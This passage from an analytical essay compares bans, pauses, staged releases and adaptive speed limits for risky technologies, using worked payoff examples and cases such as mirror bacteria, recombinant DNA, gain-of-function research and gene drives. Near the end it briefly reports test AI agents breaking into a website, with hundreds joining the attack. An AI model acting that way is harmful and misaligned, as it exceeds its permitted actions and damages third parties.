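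Work on societal adaptation assumes that dangerous AI capabilities will spread. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Jamie Bernardi and colleagues argue that controlling which systems exist becomes harder as more developers can build them. They recommend measures to avoid, defend against and remedy harmful uses such as election manipulation and cyberterrorism. Remedies matter in the example because they reduce L when blocking has failed, but they cannot help if the first failure does damage that cannot be remedied.

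### Objections and replies

The first difficulty is knowing which technologies are defensive. Sandberg recalls that when Hiram Maxim was asked whether his machine gun would make war more terrible, he said that it would make war impossible. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that do not reflect radar. Military censors saw no reason to stop him from publishing, and American engineers used his book to help design the stealth bomber. Sandberg replies that prediction is easier when a technology's danger follows from a defining feature, as with the energy released by a nuclear weapon, or when the technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly.

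Defensive work can also help attackers directly. Anyone who compares a program before and after a patch can see where the flaw was, so publishing the patch starts a race between attackers and users who have not yet installed it. Researchers preparing a vaccine may study how a pathogen could become more transmissible, and may create such a pathogen in the process.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) offers a reply based on a simple model. Large organisations hold the newest capabilities and use them for defence, and small organisations, some of them dangerous, get the same capabilities T years later. If capabilities grow at a rate g, the large organisations are always ahead by a factor of (1 + g)^T. Faster science makes this factor bigger, whatever the proportions of defensive and offensive inventions. With a lag of 20 years, the factor is 1.22 if g is 1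 per cent and 1.49 if it is 2 per cent. (These figures and the next are worked out from the model and do not appear in it.)

The result depends on the lag. The paper also considers the case in which AI gives small organisations a fraction x of the capabilities they would otherwise lack. If x is a half, the factor falls from 1.49 to 1.20, and if x is 1, faster science no longer favours defence. The model also compares only stocks of capabilities. It leaves out whether a defence has reached the people who need it, which was the problem with patches, and the possibility that an attacker needs to succeed only once.

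*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) makes a related objection about catastrophic risks. For defensive acceleration to be enough, defences would have to work in every relevant domain and block every weapon of mass destruction. The paper is pessimistic that they will, though it accepts that defences may avoid some risks. Suppose there are five such domains, and failure in any one of them causes the whole loss. An excellent defence against computer attacks then does not compensate for a poor one against engineered diseases. If the defences succeed or fail independently, each must be about 92 per cent likely to work for the overall chance of success to exceed two-thirds, and almost 99 per cent likely for it to exceed 93 per cent.

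Building defences first also requires delaying the dangerous technology. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) doubts that governments could easily achieve the coordination needed to delay several risky technologies at once. Sandberg replies that speeding up defences does not need unanimity. Stopping a risky project requires everyone who could start it to abstain, but a defence requires only one willing funder. If ten funders each have an independent 20 per cent chance of backing a useful defence, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one will. But if the project looks defensive and actually makes attacks easier, the chance that somebody funds it is also 89 per cent.

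Funding a defence does not guarantee that it will work. Sandberg borrows three conditions for a successful technological fix. The technology should act directly on the cause of the problem, people should be able to agree on whether it works, and it should improve on an existing technical core. Software patches meet all three, but tools against disinformation do not clearly meet the second, because people disagree about what counts as disinformation.

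### Mirror bacteria

The best-known recent assessment that countermeasures would not be enough concerns mirror bacteria, which do not yet exist. Many of the molecules of life come in only one of two mirror-image forms, and a mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. In December 2024, Katarzyna Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that such a bacterium might escape many of the defences of people, animals and plants, and many of the natural enemies that keep bacteria in check. They thought nobody could create one for at least a decade.

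The scientists thought medical treatment might help some infected people, but they did not expect any available measure to protect wild plants and animals on a large scale, or to stop the bacteria reliably once they were spreading. Safeguards built into the organism might fail, or someone might deliberately leave them out. The scientists recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerges that the bacteria would not be so dangerous.

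In the terms of the example, k might be high for a patient in a well-equipped hospital but close to zero for an ecosystem, which accounts for most of the possible loss. The first sign of harm could also come too late to limit the spread, so the option to withdraw would be worth little. The scientists' assessment relies on reasoning from known biology, and nobody can test it directly without making the organism. Waiting gives up little, because the technology does not exist yet and so provides no current benefit. Even a small chance that the scientists are right is therefore enough to justify holding back.

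### How mitigation changes the reason to learn

Gans finds that mitigation can weaken the case for releasing a doubtful technology to learn about it. If a government can reduce the damage without withdrawing the technology, it gains less from discovering the harm in time to withdraw it.

In the example with free withdrawal, learning from a full release is worth 6. If a countermeasure cuts the damage from 40 to 25, learning is worth only 0.2 × (25 − 10) = 3. Gans therefore describes mitigation and learning by release as substitutes. If the countermeasure cuts the damage below 10, learning is worth nothing, since the government would keep the technology even after learning that it was harmful.

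Lower damage strengthens the case for release, even though it weakens the reason to learn. With damage of 25, the full release is worth 13 instead of 10, because the technology does less harm from the start. A release is worthwhile at probabilities of harm up to 0.57 instead of 0.40. A government that expects to learn nothing would release at probabilities up to 0.40 instead of 0.25.

When a technology's release is irreversible and research can reveal the harm without a release, the reason to hold back is the damage that would continue after the harm was discovered. A countermeasure reduces that damage, so the government can use more of the technology early on. Gans calls mitigation and early use complements in this case.

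Gans's model assumes that a government can reduce the damage before it knows what the damage is. General measures such as better cybersecurity or social insurance come close to meeting this assumption. His example of a more specific measure is a digital library of historical records with unalterable time stamps, to protect against later AI forgeries. The library would have to exist before convincing forgeries do, because a time stamp proves only that a record is at least as old as the stamp. When nobody has identified the harm, as with CFCs before 1974, people cannot build a specific defence until they learn what the harm is.

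### Whether waiting produces countermeasures

Koh and Sanguanmoo point out that going slowly gives people time to build institutions, do safety research or develop a vaccine, as well as to learn about a danger. In an extension of their model, a harmful technology can become harmless over time, and wider use never speeds this up and may slow it down. Waiting is then valuable even to a government that expects to learn nothing new about the original risk.

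The example can include this effect, although the arithmetic is not theirs. Let m₀ be the probability that someone finds a complete remedy during a pause, and m₁ the probability that someone finds one during the first period after a full, irreversible release. A pause is worth 8 + 2m₀, and an immediate release is worth 4 + 8m₁. Release is better only if

m₁ > 0.5 + m₀/4

If researchers are as likely to succeed after release as during a pause, their chance of success must exceed two-thirds, as before. If they have a 90 per cent chance during a pause, their chance after release must exceed 72.5 per cent.

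A remedy may also be more likely after release than during a pause. Firms have little reason to pay for defences against a product that nobody uses, and Gans cites evidence that industries can respond strongly with risk-reducing technology once people become concerned about a harm. If nobody works on remedies during the pause, m₀ is zero, and an irreversible release is better if it has more than an even chance of producing one. Anyone who proposes a pause to build defences therefore has to explain who will build them and who will pay.

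Waiting longer also brings diminishing returns. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* argues that delaying advanced AI by an extra year might reduce the total risk to humanity, but a delay of hundreds or thousands of years probably would not. The easiest safety research gets done first, so each additional year removes less risk, while the risk that someone develops another dangerous technology in the meantime remains. On this argument, the delay should end once another year of research would remove less risk than the year adds.

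## When does partial reversibility favour a ban, a pause or a staged release?

Partial reversibility favours a pause when time or research will reveal the harm, and a staged release when only using the technology will reveal it. A ban makes sense when a technology is probably harmful and either no more evidence is expected or a pause would probably end in release regardless of the evidence. The case for a ban is weaker when a release is easier to undo, because a pause that wrongly ends in release then does less damage.

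### Why irreversibility alone is an argument for a pause

A permanent ban has no quasi-option value, because the government will not use later information to revise its decision. In the example, when the chance of harm is 0.2, a pause is worth 8, and 6 of that is quasi-option value. A permanent ban is worth 0 whatever people learn. The irreversibility of a release is therefore a reason to pause it rather than ban it permanently.

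If no new information will arrive, quasi-option value is zero and the choice depends on the ordinary cost–benefit test. In the example, that test favours release when the chance of harm is below one in four and prohibition when it is above. Suppose the chance is 0.6. Release would lose 14 per period on average. A government that paused would face the same odds a period later and prohibit the technology again, so a pause and a ban are both worth 0. The expected harm would justify prohibition even if the release were fully reversible.

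### When a ban beats a pause

The case for a pause assumes that the government will decide well when the pause ends. Suppose again that the chance of harm is 0.6 and that waiting will reveal whether the technology is harmful. There is a 0.4 chance that it proves harmless, in which case the government permits it and people gain 10. A pause is therefore worth 4 and a ban is worth 0.

Now let q be the chance that the pause lapses and a harmful technology comes into use anyway, perhaps because a legislature misses the renewal date or the developer's allies block the vote. (Earlier, in the discussion of research during a pause, q was the chance that the research succeeds.) With one later period, the pause is worth 4 − 18q if the release causes a loss of 30, and 4 − 6q if a partial reversal cuts the loss to 10. The calculations about lapses, including this one, are not from the works cited.

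| Chance that the pause lapses (q) | Pause, irreversible release (L = 30) | Pause, partly reversible release (L = 10) | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 0 |
| 0.22 | 0 | 2.7 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.67 | −8 | 0 | 0 |

The pause beats the ban when q is below 0.22 if nobody can undo the release, and below 0.67 if the government can reverse two-thirds of the loss. In general, a pause is better when

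q < (1 − μ)b / (μL)

When μ is low enough, the right side is above 1 and a pause is better than a ban even if the pause is certain to lapse. This holds for μ below 1/4 when L is 30 and below 1/2 when L is 10. If withdrawal is complete and free, a lapse does no harm, so a ban is never better than a pause. A good recall system therefore weakens the case for a ban, even on a technology that nobody should release today.

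However, the firms and officials who let a pause lapse may also resist withdrawing the product. If the government would recall it only half the time, the average L rises from 10 to 20, and the highest tolerable q falls from 0.67 to 0.33.

Longer pauses also have more chances to lapse. If a pause must be renewed every year and each renewal has a 5 per cent chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is about 23 per cent after five years and 40 per cent after ten. A single long pause carries less of this risk than a series of short ones, but gives the government fewer opportunities to respond to good news.

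### The cost of renewal and the cost of repeal

A government can later repeal a ban. If the chance of repeal after good news is 50 per cent, the ban in the example is worth 2. The pause is then better than the ban only at a lower chance of lapsing, with q below 0.11 when the release is irreversible and below 0.33 when L is 10.

Renewing a pause and repealing a ban also take effort. Suppose that either action reduces the payoff by 2, and that the government always makes the right decision. It has to renew the pause only if the technology proves harmful, so the pause is worth 4 − 0.6 × 2 = 2.8. It has to repeal the ban only if the technology proves harmless, so the ban is worth 0.4 × (10 − 2) = 3.2. When the two reductions are equal, the better policy is the one whose default is more likely to be right, which means a ban if harm is more likely than not.

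How a pause ends matters for the same reason. A pause with an expiry date ends in release unless someone acts, so q is higher than for a pause that lasts until developers have produced certain evidence. But a pause that depends on evidence can turn into a ban if nobody pays for the research or if no evidence could meet the standard.

Weak research has much the same effect. If the chance of harm is 0.6, a government should release a technology after research finds no harm only if the research was likely enough to detect it. For an irreversible release, the research must have more than a 78 per cent chance of detecting any harm. If the harm would show up in use early enough to cut L to 10, 33 per cent is enough. Below these figures, the government would keep the prohibition even after a clean result, so its pause would be worth no more than a ban. A prohibition that stops research along with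 release is therefore hard to defend as a pause.

If 10 per cent of users get the technology despite a ban or a pause, they suffer the expected harm under either policy, and the advantage of a pause over a ban shrinks only from 4 to 3.6. Enforcement costs more under a ban, because it has to continue even if the technology turns out to be harmless. A developer who expects a decision in two years may be more willing to wait than one who expects never to sell the product, but a developer who expects easy approval has less reason to help with the research.

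### When a staged release beats both

If only use can reveal whether a technology is harmful, a pause provides no new information. With a 0.6 chance of harm, a pause and a ban are again both worth 0. But a trial on 1 per cent of users that is certain to reveal any harm is worth about 3.7, even if nobody can undo the release. That is nearly as much as a pause would be worth if time alone revealed any harm.

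The trial has to stay at 1 per cent. If the technology could escape and reach everyone, the trial is worth running only when the chance of escape is below about 12 per cent for an irreversible release, or 19 per cent if L is 10. The organisers may also widen a trial too soon, which has the same effect as a pause that lapses. So a staged release needs someone who can block the next stage, and a rule about what evidence would lead them to block it.

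### A speed limit on technology

Koh and Sanguanmoo have worked out how a regulator might set the stages. In their model, a firm chooses in each period how far to scale up a technology that is either good or bad for society. A larger scale increases society's gain from a good technology and its loss from a bad one. The regulator and the firm both learn about the technology as time passes and as the scale grows, and the firm may learn more than the regulator.

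The firm's payoff is a convex function of society's, so the firm gives more weight to large gains relative to large losses than society does. For example, it might keep most of the profit from a success or avoid paying for part of the damage from a failure. This makes it too willing to take risks. The regulator can charge the firm for scaling up, and a cap is a charge so large that no firm would pay it.

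The regulator does not know what the firm has learned or exactly how willing it is to take risks, so it looks for the policy whose worst possible outcome is least bad. An adaptive speed limit caps the technology's scale in each period, and the cap can rise as evidence arrives. To find the right caps, the regulator works out how far it would scale up the technology if it were in control and had only its own information.

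By their first theorem, no other policy gives society a better guarantee than the cap, whatever the firm learns and however willing it is to take risks, within the model's limits. The worst case is a firm that knows no more than the regulator, because the regulator then can't do better than the path it would have chosen itself. A firm with more information may go more slowly than the cap allows. Since the firm is more willing to take risks than society, any news bad enough to make it hold back is also bad enough for society to want it to.

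The second theorem, which covers technologies with a finite number of possible scales, concerns whether the regulator will stick to its policy. A policy is time-consistent if the regulator never reaches a point where some other policy would be at least as good in every case and better in some. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent policy that offers the best guarantee against both kinds of uncertainty. Policies with that guarantee cannot penalise a firm on balance for reaching the cap, but they could reward it. A reward might persuade a firm with bad news to keep scaling up, so the regulator would later do better to withdraw it, which leaves the plain cap as the only time-consistent choice.

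A ban, a pause and a staged release are all speed limits in this sense. A ban keeps the limit at zero, a pause keeps it at zero until news arrives or a date passes, and a staged release raises it in steps. The theorem identifies the type of policy but not the level of the limit, so the regulator still has to estimate how likely the technology is to be harmful and how quickly evidence will appear. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set the limit and how anyone would monitor and enforce it.

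The model also makes the strong assumption that the firm never profits from a technology it knows to be bad for society. The makers of leaded petrol kept selling it for decades while public health experts warned of the danger. If a firm can profit from harm that falls on others, its decision to go faster or slower is much weaker evidence of whether the technology is safe.

### What changes if the technology can be withdrawn

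Koh and Sanguanmoo assume the scale of the technology never falls. If people can partly reverse a release, the best cap is looser. In the example with learning by release, the first-period cap rises from two-thirds of users when L is 30 to 80 per cent when L is 25, and no cap is needed when L is 20 or less. With learning by waiting, the release rule sets the first-period cap at zero when L is above 10 and removes it when L is below 10.

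The regulator must also be able to lower the cap. A limit on growth does not protect people who already have a harmful technology, so the regulator would need the power to order a recall. If recalls are expensive, it should use this power only when the news is bad enough, and leave some technologies in use at a larger scale than it would have allowed them to reach on the same evidence.

A recall is harder to promise than a cap because the regulator has to take a product away from people who use it, rather than just refuse further expansion. The losses from a recall come after the release, when the regulator can still change its mind. Koh and Sanguanmoo's proofs do not cover this case, so a speed limit with recalls might not be time-consistent. A cautious regulator would set its caps according to the recalls it expects to carry out, which may be fewer than it is able to carry out.

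Private information also becomes a problem if the firm pays for the recall. Suppose a firm learns that its product is harmful. Leaving the product in use for another period would cause a net loss of 30, of which the firm would bear 10. If a recall would cost the firm 12, it does better to keep quiet, although the recall would save society a net 18. This conflict does not arise in the original model because the firm cannot withdraw its product. A regulator that relies on recalls therefore needs its own evidence about what happens after release, or a rule that makes silence more expensive for the firm than a recall.

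### The recombinant DNA moratorium, 1974–75

In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science* asking scientists worldwide to put off some experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. They worried that bacteria might acquire resistance to antibiotics, produce toxins or carry genes from tumour viruses. The delay was to last until people had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to stop the organisms spreading.

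By most accounts scientists complied. About 150 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that increased with the estimated risk. They kept a few kinds of experiment off limits, including cloning genes from highly dangerous pathogens. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this approach into guidelines for research it funded, then relaxed them in stages from the late 1970s as no evidence of danger emerged.

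The moratorium was a conditional pause followed by a staged release, and it is a good example of the case for waiting. The feared harm was an organism that might multiply outside the laboratory, so L could have been close to its maximum. A few months' delay sacrificed little because the technique was new and had no products yet. Enforcement was easy because few laboratories could do the work, although the method was already public and nobody could have withdrawn it.

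The seven-month pause was too short to produce much new evidence about the danger, however. It mainly produced two countermeasures, an agreed system of precautions and plans for weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. NIH later relaxed the rules because of evidence from experiments done under them. Since the hazards turned out to be much smaller than people had feared, the episode doesn't show whether the precautions would have contained a dangerous organism.

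### The gain-of-function funding pause, 2014–17

Some researchers alter viruses in ways that may make them more harmful or more transmissible, to learn how a pandemic might start. Other scientists fear that a laboratory accident could start one. In January 2012, influenza researchers began a voluntary 60-day pause in part of this work, which ended up lasting a year.

In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous to mammals or more transmissible among them through the respiratory route. It also asked researchers already funded for such work to stop voluntarily. The pause was to last until the government had assessed the risks and benefits and adopted a policy. NIH lifted it in December 2017, when the US health department introduced a special review for proposals involving potential pandemic pathogens. Francis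 Collins, then NIH's director, said the pause had stopped 21 projects, ten of which received exemptions before it ended.

The pause ended with a decision, under a condition the government had announced in advance, rather than lapsing. It is a poorer example of learning by waiting. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific wrote a long assessment of the risks, but the available records of laboratory accidents were sparse, and better records might have helped more than extra time. The government could also have commissioned the same assessment without the pause, so the pause helped mainly by preventing risky experiments during the review.

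Relying on gain-of-function experiments to reveal their own dangers is risky, because the first clear evidence that a project was too dangerous could be an escaped virus, which would be impossible to recall. A staged release does not help when a single escape could cause the whole loss, so the choice is between a pause and a ban. The US government's earlier pause covered only its own funding, so other countries and private funders could still pay for the work. In May 2025 President Trump again suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials had written a new policy, which suggests that a pause can end in a decision that a later government considers inadequate.

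### The vote on engineered wild species, October 2025

The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose members include governments, conservation groups and Indigenous peoples' organisations, considered a moratorium on releasing engineered wild species at its 2025 congress in Abu Dhabi. The sponsors of IUCN's *Moratorium on genetically engineering wild species in natural ecosystems* (2025) wanted members to consider only releases without modified wild organisms that could reproduce and spread in nature. Gene drives were the most obvious target. The draft put to the full assembly would have applied "until the IUCN World Conservation Congress formally votes to decide otherwise", and it allowed contained research to continue.

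Although it was called a moratorium, this proposal was a ban in the sense used here, because it had no end date and would have stayed in force until a vote repealed it. The congress usually meets every four years, so that vote could have come years after the evidence for repeal. Irreversibility was among the main arguments for the proposal. The sponsors' explanatory memorandum, which IUCN (2025) published with the motion, mentioned the "lack of retrievability" as an obstacle to managing the risks. Opponents worried about the harm that waiting could do. *Innovation Wins* (2025), by Revive & Restore, a group that promotes genetic techniques in conservation, weighed the moratorium against a biodiversity crisis that threatens more than a million species.

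IUCN's *8th Sitting vote results* (2025) shows that members approved five amendments to the motion on 15 October and then rejected the amended motion, but it gives no vote counts. GMWatch's *IUCN votes on gene editing in conservation* (2025), an account by campaigners against genetic engineering, puts the margin at one vote. Down To Earth's *Amid concurrence and disagreement over various issues, SBSTTA28 ends in Nairobi* (2026) also describes the vote as close. The decision does not bind governments.

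At the same congress, members adopted a policy of assessing each case separately, with 88 per cent in favour by Revive & Restore's count. The policy (IUCN, 2025) calls for a staged approach, enforceable conditions on containment and monitoring, and contingency plans. Under the policy, risk assessors should consider whether people could remedy bad consequences, which amounts to estimating L, and what would happen if nothing were done. In announcing the policy, IUCN (2025) said that it neither supports nor opposes synthetic biology, the broad term for engineering living things.

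Assessing each case separately makes sense because L varies so much among engineered organisms. An ordinary engineered gene that makes its carriers less fit dies out by itself, while a self-propagating gene drive can spread from a small release, and no one has reversed one in the wild. The rejected motion would have treated them alike. A staged release is a reasonable way to learn about the ordinary gene. A gene drive may spread beyond the site of a field trial, so the remaining option is to pause releases and continue research in cages and models.

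The news site Grist reports that a nonprofit working against malaria released 16,000 modified mosquitoes in Burkina Faso in August 2025, and that the authorities shut the trial down a week later. The mosquitoes carried no gene drive, so stopping early was a workable way to reverse the release, but it also meant researchers could not learn much from it.

The Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research's *Position Paper on IUCN Policy on synthetic biology* (2025) called the moratorium redundant because the policy already lets each government take precautions and decide case by case. That argument is good for organisms that stay where people put them, but weaker for gene drives that cross borders, because one government's approval may decide the matter for its neighbours. If ten neighbouring governments each have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly approving a harmful drive, the chance that at least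 one does so is 40 per cent. With the odds in the ban example, a pause on an irreversible release stops being better than a ban at 22 per cent, well below that figure. The IUCN policy asks governments to consider risks across borders and to work together, but gives nobody a veto.

Campaigners also expect case-by-case assessment to turn into general permission. GMWatch describes this as the usual pattern but gives no figures. A prohibition, however, has little effect on L if nobody enforces it. In 2004 IUCN adopted a resolution for a moratorium on further releases of genetically modified organisms, and the area planted with genetically modified crops more than doubled over the next fifteen years.

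Some earlier proposals went further. Governments at a UN biodiversity meeting rejected a global moratorium on gene drives that might have covered some laboratory research as well as field trials, according to Scientific American's *Gene Drive Moratorium Shot Down at UN Meeting*. Scientists feared that it would make their research harder. The 2025 motion allowed contained research, which could produce information during a pause, but it set no date or condition for using that information.

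The dispute continues under the UN Convention on Biological Diversity. Down To Earth reports that countries negotiated a plan on synthetic biology in Nairobi in July 2026 but could not agree on whether to set up a new expert group. The parties meet next in Yerevan from 19 to 30 October 2026.

### Calls to pace AI development

The 2023 letter asking for a pause in AI training cited the need for confidence that the risks were manageable. In June 2026, Koh and Sanguanmoo thought the letter had been premature, because stronger systems had caused no significant harm and people had learned a great deal from scaling them up. The following month, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the website Hugging Face. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack. The incident is evidence of learning by use, though OpenAI had not released the agents in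 the ordinary sense.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation, according to the news agency ANI. These proposals resemble a speed limit more than a pause, since development would continue while outsiders gathered evidence. Later that month, the Associated Press reported, OpenAI suspended training of its latest models and said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. OpenAI itself decides whether it has met this condition, so the risk that the pause ends too early depends partly on how much the delay costs the company.

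Some releases are easier to reverse than others, which is one reason to set different limits for them. A company can switch off a model that it hosts, but not copies of weights that it has published. A speed limit could therefore let hosted models spread faster and require more evidence before a company publishes weights. It would do little to prevent harm that occurs during training or testing, before release.

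### Which policy suits which technology

The table shows the favoured policy at different chances of harm (μ) in the example with two equal periods. It assumes that a government will use whatever ability it has to reverse a release. It also assumes that a small trial stays contained and is certain to reveal the harm, except when only wide use can reveal it, in which case the chance of finding it is proportional to the number of users. In the last two rows, a pause would do as well as a ban only if it were sure not to lapse.

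| What reveals the harm in time | Withdrawal complete and free (L = 0) | Two-thirds of the loss reversible (L = 10) | Irreversible (L = 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time, or research without release | Release if μ is below 0.25, otherwise pause | Release if μ is below 0.20, otherwise pause; ban if μ is above 0.50 and a lapse is likely enough | Release if μ is below 0.14, otherwise pause; ban if μ is above 0.25 and a lapse is likely enough |
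| A small trial | Wide release if μ is below 0.25, otherwise staged release | Wide release if μ is below 0.20, otherwise staged release | Wide release if μ is below 0.14, otherwise staged release |
| Only wide use | Wide release if μ is below 0.40, otherwise ban | Wide release if μ is below 0.33, otherwise ban | Wide release if μ is below 0.14, staged release up to 0.29, ban above that |
| Nothing | Release if μ is below 0.25, otherwise ban | Release if μ is below 0.25, otherwise ban | Release if μ is below 0.25, otherwise ban |
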